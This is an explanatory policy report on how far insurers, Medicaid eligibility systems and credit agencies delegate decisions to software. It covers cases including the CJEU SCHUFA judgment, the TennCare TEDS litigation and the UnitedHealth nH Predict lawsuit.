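# Automated decisions on insurance, employment and lethal force: the power already delegated to machines

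## What counts as a machine deciding

Insurers use software to help decide whom to accept and which treatments to pay for, employers to help decide whom to interview and whom to dismiss, and armed forces to help decide whom to attack. People disagree about how much of this work the software does. Critics say that machines make these decisions, including who gets killed in war. The institutions usually answer that the software only assists and that a person makes the final decision.

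Among the critics, Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that private health insurers in the United States widely use algorithms to approve and deny coverage, with life-and-death consequences where an insurer overrides a physician. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, gave a typical reply to a woman whom a lender had turned down. It said that it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the actual decisions. Her case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) records a finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when SCHUFA's score was too low. The lender could have attributed the refusal to the score as easily as SCHUFA attributed it to the lender.

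Delegated power is a better measure than whether a machine "decides," which is too coarse a distinction. An institution delegates power when it gives a machine the ability to settle an outcome for a person. Four degrees of delegated power are enough to sort most systems.

### Four degrees of delegated power

In the weakest arrangement, an insurer handling claims for storm damage to roofs uses software only to inform a claims handler. The software looks up the wind speeds for the night in question and the date of the last repair, and the handler reads the file and decides whether to pay.

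In another arrangement, the software makes a recommendation and a person judges the case. The screen shows "refuse" and a reason, next to the photographs and the roofer's letter, and nothing happens until the handler has reviewed them and decided.

The insurer could also let the software act unless someone stops it. Refusal letters would go out at five o'clock each day. The handler could pull any of them from a list before then, but if she were ill, they would all go out.

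At the far end, the software decides and acts. The customer uploads photographs and receives a refusal within a minute, without anyone at the insurer opening the file. This is an automated decision in the strict sense, because the system's output determines the outcome and no person judges the individual case.

The program could be the same in all four versions. Only the office around it has changed.

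Two phrases common in writing about weapons describe the middle of this range. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Both phrases apply even if the person gives the decision no thought. A handler who presses "approve" two seconds after each file opens is still in the loop. A system that officially only recommends can therefore decide in practice, which is the main reason the institutions' reply needs checking case by case.

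One reason human reviewers come to defer to software is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists have studied in experiments. Managers may also encourage deference by expecting reviewers to get through forty files an hour, or by asking them to explain in writing every disagreement with the software but no agreement.

### Questions that place a real system

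A machine is deciding when a change in its output would change the outcome. Suppose a system recommends that an insurer refuse a claim. If the insurer would have paid had the system recommended payment, with everything else in the file the same, then the system's output decides the claim, regardless of who formally has authority over it.

This is the most important question, but by itself it would count too many cases as machine decisions. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, the legal scholar Coglianese (2023) gives the example of an official who penalises a food company for storing perishable food too warm. The official need not know how a thermometer works, only that it reads accurately. If the reading had been lower, there would have been no penalty, yet few people would say that the thermometer punished anyone. One difference between this case and a prediction that someone will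 default on a loan is presumably that the official can take a second reading. The prediction cannot be checked this way when it is used, so the person relying on it needs some other way to notice that it is wrong.

A second question is whether the reviewer sees the evidence. Someone who sees only a number may dislike it but has no evidence to challenge it with. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the authority's July 2025 guidance on human review requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, so the reviewer should have more information about the case than the algorithm had.

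A handler with 300 files in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open it. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned in *Consultation meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decision making* (2025) that time pressure can affect the result and that review must not be merely symbolic.

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the same regulator suggested organisations track it. The rate is useful but easy to misread, because a rate near zero could mean either that the system is very accurate or that reviewers approve its outputs without checking them. Distinguishing the two requires an independent estimate of the system's errors. If a system gets 10 of every 100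 cases wrong and reviewers change one of those 100, at least nine wrong outcomes go through with human approval.

The final question is whether the affected person can get the outcome reversed. An appeal does not change who settled the matter originally, but it does change how much power the first outcome carries. A refusal is a nuisance if one phone call can undo it, but close to final if undoing it takes a year of litigation and the person needs the money now. Nobody can reverse a lethal strike, so only what people do beforehand can make a difference.

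### Rules, statistical models and language models

None of these questions is about how advanced the software is. Three kinds of software are in use, and they work quite differently.

With written rules, a person sets out conditions and the program applies them. For example, it refuses a claim if the policy lapsed before the storm. Anyone who can read the rule can predict and explain the output.

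A statistical model uses records of past cases to predict something about a person, usually as a numerical score that someone else may act on. The CJEU described SCHUFA's scores as based on the assumption that someone who shares certain characteristics with a group will behave as that group has behaved. Coglianese distinguishes traditional statistics, in which people select the variables and can see how much each one explains, from machine learning, in which the algorithm finds its own patterns in the data. It is harder to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular forecast.

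Language models learn from very large amounts of text and can read and write ordinary language. One of them could read the roofer's letter directly, whereas a conventional scoring model cannot use it until someone has turned it into data. The language model could then summarise the claim, recommend a refusal and draft the letter to the customer. The draft may give fluent reasons for the refusal, but those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation.

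A score becomes a decision only when someone attaches a consequence to it. Coglianese imagines a benefits office whose system takes in a claimant's medical records, estimates the probability that the claimant qualifies, and compares it with a set threshold. The model may be very complex, but the threshold that turns its prediction into a decision is a one-line written rule.

This is why the degree of delegation doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. A computer of the 1970s could apply the rule "refuse any claim that arrives more than thirty days after the storm", and if the refusal letters go out automatically, it decides and acts. A state-of-the-art language model that only summarises files for a claims handler informs. Coglianese also describes a system that the US Veterans Administration adopted because it predicted which veterans were at higher risk of suicide better than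 experienced psychiatrists did. Its forecasts could fall under any of the four degrees, depending on what the clinic does with them. Schneier and Sanders note that people and machines ran many government programmes together long before language models existed.

Better software can still make a difference indirectly. It can take over tasks that used to need a human reader, and reviewers have less reason to look closely as it becomes more accurate.

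### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The European Union has tried to set a legal boundary within this range. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own safeguards.

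An organisation can get around the word "solely" by putting a person at the end of the process. In the SCHUFA case, that person worked for a different company. The woman, OQ in the court papers, asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

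In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision, which the Court read broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person, and the Court concluded that it did because a low score was found to lead to a refusal nearly always.

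The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, a borrower could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe one and the bank generally would not have the information to give one.

In terms of the four degrees, SCHUFA described its own work as informing. The Court looked at what happened to people with low scores and concluded that the score played a determining role. A company that produces such a score can therefore no longer escape Article 22 just because another company formally makes the decision. The Court also held that the article is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

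The judgment did not outlaw credit scoring. As the National Law Review explained, the Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. The Court also did not define how much a lender must rely on a score to rely on it "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. Someone has to establish that fact again for another lender, and courts have disagreed about who must do so.

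In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a German regional court, presumed that a credit agency's paying customers rely on its scores unless the agency shows otherwise. The claimant had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them had refused. The court thought it highly unusual for a bank to look again at a small loan after a bad score. It awarded her €3,000 in damages and ordered the agency to disclose, for each piece of data it had used, what her score would have been without it.

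Two months later the appeal court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) took the opposite view in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), a notice that it intended to dismiss a similar claim. The agency had told three lenders that the probability of the man paying was under 4%. The judges wanted him to prove that a lender had relied on a score, and he could not. They had a serious point, because the agency had also passed on two missed payments and an entry in the public register of debtors, and a bank would normally refuse a loan on those facts alone. Low scores and refusals can occur together without one causing the other, so a high refusal rate does not fully establish whether changing the output would change the outcome.

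The difficulty with the Nuremberg position is that the bank holds the evidence. The borrower cannot see it, and the court accepted that the agency cannot either. The court's standard for human involvement is also fairly low. The reviewer must be more than formally involved and have the necessary information and competence, but need only pick out implausible results. An office that lets the software act unless someone stops it might well meet that standard.

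Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has also asked for proof of a concrete case, in a dispute over the right to an explanation. The EU court had strengthened that right in a case about a refused mobile phone contract. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the automated decision. In June 2026 the Austrian court overturned an order to provide an explanation because the lower court had shown only that the score might have influenced a decision, and had not identified a particular decision that rested on it.

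It is less certain how far the SCHUFA reasoning extends beyond credit. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers, and a vendor that scores job applicants for an employer is in roughly the same position as SCHUFA. But the Court answered a question about credit agencies, and an applicant would have the same difficulty proving that the employer relied on the score.

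Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that it would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that a compromise text from April 2026 kept the prohibition but loosened the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it instead. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks on the final law cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position.

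## Who is accepted for insurance

An insurer can refuse to sell or renew a policy, or it can accept a customer and later refuse to pay a claim, for instance for a treatment. The first kind of refusal is part of underwriting, in which an insurer decides whether to accept a customer and at what price. Unlike a policyholder whose claim is denied, someone without a policy has no contract to argue from, and may find out they are uninsured only when a mortgage lender or a hospital asks for proof of cover.

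In the United States, private insurers and state governments have both automated much of the work of deciding whom to insure. Private insurers use software mostly to predict how much a customer will cost, while public programmes use it mostly to compare records, because they have to establish whether a person meets the legal conditions.

### Credit scores, prescriptions and roofs

Most US car and home insurers use a credit-based insurance score, a number that predicts insurance losses from a person's borrowing record. Like a loan score, it is based on late payments, the amount of debt, the age of the accounts and recent applications for credit, but the model was trained to predict claims instead of repayment.

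A customer enters their name, address and car details on a website. The insurer's system requests the score from an outside company, which returns it in seconds. The system uses a table to convert the score into a tier, then combines the tier with the driving record, car and postcode to produce either a price or a message that the company cannot offer cover. State regulators may have examined the table beforehand, but usually no person looks at the individual quote.

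A few states, including California and Massachusetts, do not allow credit scoring in car insurance. Many others forbid an insurer to refuse or drop a customer *solely* because of credit information. The word "solely" weakens this rule as it does Article 22 of the GDPR, and arguably more so, because the insurer can get around the rule without involving a person. It can add a second factor, such as an earlier claim, which also comes from a database.

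Life insurers traditionally had an examiner take blood and urine, and an underwriter read the results along with letters from the applicant's doctors, which could take weeks. In accelerated underwriting, the insurer skips the examination for applicants its software rates as good risks. With the applicant's permission, the system collects their prescription history, driving record, earlier insurance applications and often a credit-based score. Written rules remove some applicants at once, such as those with a prescription for a serious illness. A statistical model then estimates the risk of the rest, and anyone whose estimated risk is low enough can receive an offer the same day.

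In many of these programmes, the software can accept applicants without human review but cannot reject them. Those it does not accept go to a human underwriter and have the usual examination. This is a sensible way to divide the work, since an applicant the model wrongly fails to accept only has to take a blood test and wait a few weeks. Some policies sold online have no such fallback, and the software declines applicants outright.

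The fallback also affects what an insurer can learn about its mistakes. The insurer can send a random sample of approved applicants for an examination anyway and count how many the model rated too favourably. When the software declines people outright, the insurer never finds out how many would have been good customers, because it doesn't track how long they live.

Home insurance policies usually run for a year, and insurers have a newer tool for deciding which ones to renew. Companies that photograph neighbourhoods from aircraft sell insurers the images, often with software that outlines each roof, scores its condition and checks for hazards such as overhanging branches or debris in the yard. The insurer sets a threshold, and houses that don't meet it go on a list for non-renewal.

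Once the list is made, an employee may look at every photograph, an inspector may visit, or the letters may go out without either check. Insurers rarely publish which they do, so a homeowner generally cannot tell whether a person saw the photograph. A home may be listed by mistake if the photograph predates a new roof, or if a shadow or harmless stain looks like damage from above. A homeowner who sends in newer photographs may get the decision reversed, but the policy may end before that happens. If it lapses, a mortgage lender can buy more expensive cover and charge the owner for it.

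Online car quotes involve the highest of the four degrees of delegated power, in which the software decides and acts. The same is true of accelerated life underwriting for acceptances, but usually not for refusals. Insurers could use aerial images at any of the four degrees.

### What the regulators have counted

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US states coordinate insurance regulation, has surveyed insurers about artificial intelligence one line of business at a time. It published the first three reports between December 2022 and December 2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page. NAIC (2025) lists their main figures alongside those for health insurance.

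| Line of insurance | Date of report | Insurers that use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it |
|---|---|---|
| Car | December 2022 | 88% |
| Home | August 2023 | 70% |
| Life | December 2023 | 58% |
| Health | May 2025 | 92% |

These percentages can overstate how much insurers use AI, because they count an insurer that only plans to explore it the same as one that uses it throughout its business. The figure for health insurance is stricter, with 84% of insurers telling the NAIC that they currently use AI or machine learning in some capacity.

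The home and health survey results are not comparable with each other either. The home survey, in which 136 of 194 companies (70%) answered yes, covered only what NAIC (2023) called "more advanced" models. The health survey, in which 92% did, also counted generalised linear models, a family of ordinary statistical formulas that insurers have used for decades. The difference in definition may explain some of the gap.

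Three years ago, 54% of companies in the home survey used some form of AI for claims, 47% for underwriting and 35% for setting rates, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC* reported. Car insurers also used it mostly in claims, and Hilton's *NAIC survey* reported that the 193 respondents said they were avoiding the more controversial uses. The home figures do not show how many insurers let AI make the final underwriting decision.

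The regulators have since begun examining companies individually. In March 2026, 12 states began piloting an evaluation tool to ask insurers how they use and govern AI, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). August minutes in NAIC (2026) show that regulators aim to adopt final documents at the autumn national meeting.

The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, suggested that the tool leave out algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. The regulators refused at a meeting in December 2025 because such systems still influence decisions, according to the minutes in NAIC (2026). Their reason is directly relevant to the reply that software only assists. The EU's top court had reasoned similarly about SCHUFA two years earlier, although it required much more than influence.

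### How Medicaid software renews and ends cover

Medicaid is the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, funded jointly by the federal government and the states. Each state runs a computer system that determines whether a person meets the conditions for coverage, without pricing their risk.

Tennessee's programme, TennCare, is the best documented, because a federal court examined it in detail. The consulting firm Deloitte built and still maintains its eligibility system, TEDS. TEDS can decide eligibility without human intervention, which neither of the two systems the state used before 2019 could do.

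The state reviews most enrollees' eligibility once a year, although several categories, with hundreds of thousands of members, are exempt. It also checks when something changes that could affect eligibility, such as a birthday, a move or a new job. TEDS first checks the information it already holds and outside records the state may consult. If those show that the person still qualifies, in the same category or another, it renews the cover without the person having to do anything. Otherwise the state sends a partly completed form and may ask for documents such as proof of income. If the person does not reply, or the answers show that they no longer qualify, TEDS generates a notice that cover will end.

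The last step treats a missing reply as a refusal, so someone who has moved, who is in hospital or whose letter went to the wrong house gets the same result as someone who earns too much. The first step is therefore very important, because people whose records match don't have to reply.

Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 100,000 annual renewals a month and another 200,000 checks after a change in circumstances. Staff could not read that many files closely, so even a small defect in the rules would affect many people.

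### The renewal error of 2023

US states suspended most Medicaid cancellations during the Covid-19 pandemic and resumed them in April 2023. Within months, many of their systems turned out to be making the same mistake.

Children can qualify for Medicaid at a higher family income than their parents. A mother may therefore have to send in more information even though existing records already show that her two children are eligible. The correct procedure is to renew the children's coverage automatically and write to the mother. But some systems flagged the entire household and dropped everyone in it when nobody replied, according to an Associated Press story summarised in KFF Health News' *Medicaid To Be Reinstated For Nearly 500,000 People Mistakenly Removed*. HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries* describes this as a programming error that applied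 automatic renewal to the family rather than the individual.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, wrote to every state on 30 August 2023 to ask whether its system did this. By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had reported that theirs did. They had to pause the affected cancellations unless they could prevent wrongful ones some other way. CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that nearly 500,000 people would regain cover. The reinstatements had yet to happen, and some states expected the repairs to their systems to take months.

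The figure also covers only one kind of defect. *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto Renewal* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2023) points out that the figure leaves out Texas, which had told CMS that it was assessing people individually. But Texas renewed very few people automatically, so nearly every family had to complete the paperwork. The state had already ended cover for between 500,000 and 750,000 children, though some of them may no longer have qualified.

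A wrongful cancellation of this kind looks like an ordinary one. The file shows that the state asked for information and the family did not respond, and both are true. A caseworker who opened it would have had to ask why the state had written to the children at all.

### The TennCare ruling

In August 2024, Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a class action by people who had lost TennCare cover since March 2019. He found that the programme had violated the Medicaid Act, the Constitution's guarantee of due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He wrote that poor and disabled Tennesseans "should not require luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law gives them.

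Michael Hill's case shows the most technical of the defects. Federal law lets some disabled people keep Medicaid when another Social Security payment replaces their federal cash benefit. Hill qualified as a disabled adult child, a category in which the state ignores Social Security income. When TennCare moved his data into TEDS, the system put him in a related category, which ignores only cost-of-living increases in that income. TEDS therefore counted too much of his income, found him over the limit and began to end his cover. Its arithmetic was correct for that category, but it should then have checked whether he qualified as a disabled adult child, which it did not do.

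For several months TEDS also failed to load some of the markers that identify people in such categories. Staff could find the markers elsewhere in the data but did not consistently check for them.

DiJuana Davis lost her cover for a simpler reason. An older system had given her family and another family the same case number, and TennCare merged the two when it transferred the records. The state then sent its requests for information to the wrong address. She never received them, and TEDS ended cover for her and her five children on 26 August 2019. She found out when she telephoned three days later, and could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. According to the court's findings, the agency had no way of knowing which other people it had put in the wrong household, and relied on them to appeal or apply again.

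TEDS also generated the notices, using if-then rules to insert set phrases into a template. Every notice included the statement "we looked at you for different kinds of coverage". The court found the notices misleading because TEDS had not consistently considered every category. This error is serious because it can discourage people who qualify under another category from looking for it.

Crenshaw ruled for the plaintiffs, at least in part, on ten of the fifteen issues and found that they had not proved the rest. He credited many TennCare staff with diligent work, but Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court* quotes his finding that the agency "sat on its hands for months" before correcting system-wide errors. Fierce Healthcare's *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules* reported that the ruling settled liability and left the remedy for later, with the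 two sides going to mediation first.

Other states have had similar problems. In *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, Pradhan and Liss (2024) drew on state audits, court documents and interviews, and found that these systems had produced faulty notices, sent paperwork to wrong addresses and frozen for hours. In *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) reported that Michigan refused Marie Noon in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, although she was eligible. Noon, a former bank manager who was good with computers, needed months to get the mistake reversed and wanted to give up several times. People who do give up leave no appeal to count, so it is hard to know how many there are.

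### Automating the work requirement

States are now adding a much more complicated test to these systems. From 1 January 2027, a 2025 federal law will require many adults under 65 to show that they work, study or volunteer in order to get or keep Medicaid. The rule applies to people who qualify through the programme's expansion to more low-income adults, which covered nearly 20 million people in 2025. Their coverage will also come up for renewal twice a year instead of once.

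CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) requires 80 hours of qualifying activity a month, or half-time study. Anyone who earns $580 in a month, equal to 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, also meets the requirement, so a person on $20 an hour needs only 29 hours. The earnings option makes the check easier to automate, because wage databases record pay more reliably than hours. The rule exempts many people, including parents of children under 14, carers for disabled people and the "medically frail".

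States must first try to establish whether a person complies or is exempt from data they have or should have, as NASDDDS's *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* explains. If that fails, the state sends a notice, and the person has 30 days to prove one or the other. If they don't, they can lose their cover.

*An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of officials in 43 states early that year. Most states planned to reuse the sources of income data they already had, such as quarterly wage records, food assistance files and The Work Number, a payroll database run by the credit bureau Equifax. Eighteen states had found new sources. Ten planned to look up students in a national enrolment database, and seven planned to verify self-employed people's income, with their consent, through gig-work platforms or bank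 accounts. Thirty-two states planned to search past Medicaid claims to identify the medically frail, and some had begun to list the diagnosis and treatment codes that would count.

When a seriously ill person first applies for Medicaid, the system has no claims showing the illness. Wage records arrive late, and hardly any database records volunteering. In focus groups, officials from eight states estimated that data matching could settle the status of between 60% and 80% of current enrollees who will face the requirement. As a crude estimate, if that share held for all 20 million, between 4 and 8 million people would depend on receiving a letter and sending in proof on time.

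Newer AI plays a small part so far. Six states told Tolbert and colleagues that they planned to use it, and another 21 had not decided. Five of the six wanted it to process documents and improve record matching. KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements* reports that Maryland and New Mexico planned to use it to analyse claims, and that Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma planned to use it to help enrollees find and upload documents. Most of the work falls to firms that already run the old systems. Of the 30 states that planned to keep their existing contractor, 16 use Deloitte.

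States also face new penalties for improper payments, and some of the officials said these could make states more cautious about which data they accept. This may matter more than the choice of software. A state that risks a penalty for covering someone ineligible has a reason to set its system to ask for more proof, and each extra request makes it more likely that an eligible person will drop out.

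When Arkansas briefly imposed Medicaid work rules some years ago, most of those who lost cover had failed to file the paperwork correctly in time rather than failed to meet the rules, KFF Health News notes. Nebraska started early under the new law, in May 2026, and *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reports the same pattern there. A cancer patient was among those told they had lost cover, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). The article also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the policy will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. That estimate includes people who do not meet the requirement, so it is not a count of errors.

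In November 2026 the federal government offered states more time to test and improve their systems for checking Medicaid work requirements. Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, explains that states can take until 30 June 2027, and that until then they must still run the new check but need not end cover for people who fail it. States have until 11 December to decide, and about a dozen had said they would take the extra time, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Iowa declined and was due to begin on 1 December.

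During the six-month delay, a state can see whom its system would have cut off while those people are still insured and easier to reach. It could call a random sample of 1,000 of them and find out how many actually work or qualify for an exemption. This would give the state an error rate before anyone wrongly loses coverage.

### A rule engine that learns nothing

The court described TEDS as a series of business rules converted into an algorithm. People at TennCare and Deloitte wrote and approved those rules, and the system did not learn anything from data. Whether such a system counts as artificial intelligence depends on the definition. The NAIC's home insurance survey would have left it out as not advanced enough, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

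The answer made no difference to Davis. If TEDS had renewed her cover on 26 August 2019, she could have had her operation. Nobody looked at her case before the cover ended, so the decision was fully automated.

In the cases of Davis and Hill, TEDS determined outcomes that no official had chosen. Itיטreated two families with the same case number as one household, and it tested a disabled man against the wrong limit. The people formally in charge learned of these outcomes afterwards. A defender of TennCare could object that a rule engine has no power of its own and only carries out human decisions, since legislators set the income limits and a TennCare director had the final say over the design of TEDS. That is a fair description of what happens when a family loses cover because it earns too much, but not of what happened to Davis and Hill.

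The label matters more when someone tries to correct an error. Engineers can read a written rule, find the faulty condition and fix it for everybody. A faulty rule also treats everyone in the same position alike, which helps explain how CMS could describe the 2023 error in one letter and ask every state to look for it. A learned model may have no single faulty line to find. But even with readable rules, TennCare wrongly cancelled coverage for months and could not list the people it had put in the wrong households.

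Whether a system is labelled AI can also determine which laws apply, so a person who loses cover because of a rule engine may not be protected by laws written for AI. Article 22 of the GDPR avoids this problem because it refers to automated processing, whether or not the software uses machine learning.

### Wider access, and who bears the errors

Automation has considerable benefits. TEDS can often approve an application or a renewal overnight. CMS calls automatic renewal one of the strongest tools states have for keeping eligible people insured, and the Texas figures suggest that eligible people can lose coverage without it. Accelerated underwriting lets a healthy applicant fill in a few forms instead of taking a blood test and waiting weeks.

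People are not necessarily more accurate either. In May 2023 TennCare wrote to tell Patrick Guyton, a disabled man who had been in one of its programmes since 1992, that his cover would soon end. An employee had not seen his category marker in the usual place and had not checked the other places it could be. The software had made the marker hard to find, but a person made the mistake, and more staff doing the same job would probably have made more such mistakes.

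Software applies its rules consistently, so a mistake in it can harm many more families than a careless caseworker could. The 2023 error affected families in 30 states. The harm also depends on what the institution does when its data are inconclusive. A life insurer may send doubtful cases to an underwriter, which leaves the insurer to resolve the uncertainty. Medicaid leaves that to the enrollee, who receives a letter with a deadline. Either could adopt the other's procedure without changing its software.

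Proxy discrimination is a different problem, because it can occur when the software works as intended. An insurer may leave race out of its model but include something that stands in for it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked for this in car insurance in 2007. It found that credit-based scores still predicted claims after it added race to the statistical model, so the scores were not only a stand-in for race. Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10% when the model ignored race and by 8.9% when it took race into account, so only about one percentage point of the increase came from the scores acting as a proxy.

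Insurers can reasonably cite this as evidence that the scores do measure risk. They also argue that better predictions let them accept customers they would otherwise refuse. The FTC found this plausible but had little hard data to measure it. The remaining 8.9% still meant higher prices for Black customers on average. US lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm to a protected group whatever the intent, and even an accurate score can cause it. One FTC commissioner dissented from the report, partly because it relied on data that insurers had supplied voluntarily.

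The FTC's test is almost twenty years old and covered one kind of score in one line of insurance. It does not show whether a roof score or a life insurer's model acts as a proxy for race. Insurers would struggle to test this themselves because they generally do not record their customers' race. The FTC had to match policies to government records that included it.

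## Which treatment a health insurer pays for

US health insurers generally cover only care they consider medically necessary, so they can refuse to pay for treatment a doctor has ordered. They check this at different points. With prior authorization, the doctor has to get the insurer's approval before the treatment, or the insurer will not pay. An insurer can also review care under way and stop paying from a certain date, or refuse the bill after the treatment.

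Insurers use software at each of these points. UnitedHealth and Humana have used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. Cigna built a system called PxDx to check bills after treatment. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR, in which private companies use AI to screen requests for prior authorization. Officially, a doctor or other clinician is responsible for every medical refusal in all three cases.

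### How a forecast can become a limit

More than half of the people on Medicare get it through Medicare Advantage, plans that private insurers run with public money. After a fall or a stroke, they may need weeks of post-acute care in a nursing facility or rehabilitation centre. The insurer has to decide whether to pay for this care and when to stop paying.

A company called naviHealth developed nH Predict to estimate how long this care should last. UnitedHealth began using it in 2019 and bought naviHealth the following year. Patients and their families describe the tool in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth. They say it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date.

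A forecast of this kind describes similar patients as a group. Suppose 1,000 past patients resembled an 85-year-old woman with a broken hip, and half went home within 17 days. The other half needed longer, and the insurer cannot tell from the 17-day forecast which half she is in. She may have a wound that heals slowly, or a flight of stairs up to her front door. Her therapists know about such things, and a reviewer at the insurer could treat the forecast as a starting point and take them into account.

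In 2023 naviHealth set its staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to internal documents reported by the health news site STAT. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) summarises that reporting. On a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. Recoveries vary by much more than that, so reviewers who judged each patient's condition independently would almost certainly miss the target. Even if managers looked only at the average across many patients, staff would have to offset each long stay by ending others early.

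The families also allege that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions. If that is true, the predictions worked as a limit on payment, although officially they were only recommendations.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a class action filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

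*Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) describes similar cases among the other patients. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for most of them after one to three weeks, and refused one man any post-acute care. Frank Perry entered care four times, and each time the insurer stopped paying after 10 to 19 days. The pattern is suggestive, but the patients' lawyers chose the cases, and a human reviewer applying strict rules might have produced it too.

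UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum disputes the allegations. It maintains that nH Predict supports care and does not adjudicate claims, and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Even if this is accurate, the families could still have a case, because a medical director may sign every denial and still not be free in practice to choose a date far from the forecast.

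The "90% error rate" in the complaint covers only denials that patients appealed, so it is not the tool's overall error rate.

In October 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care had risen from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to the families' motion. These figures are more useful because they cover all claims, including those nobody appealed. But UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's services and its algorithm at the same time, so the rise doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed. It also doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

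In February 2025 the judge let two contract claims go ahead and dismissed others because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The families say it broke that promise, and the company's defence is that clinical staff and physicians do make the decisions.

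UnitedHealthcare wanted the court to look first at whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named patients. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over training materials, savings projections from the naviHealth purchase, documents about an internal AI review board, and the appraisals and pay records of staff who worked on these claims. UnitedHealthcare must also identify the medical directors and care coordinators who took part in denying care to 300 potential members of the class. Some of the records go back to January 2017, well before the insurer started using nH Predict, because the court wanted a baseline. The deadline was 30 March, according to Herman (2026), one of the two STAT reporters whose investigation prompted the suit.

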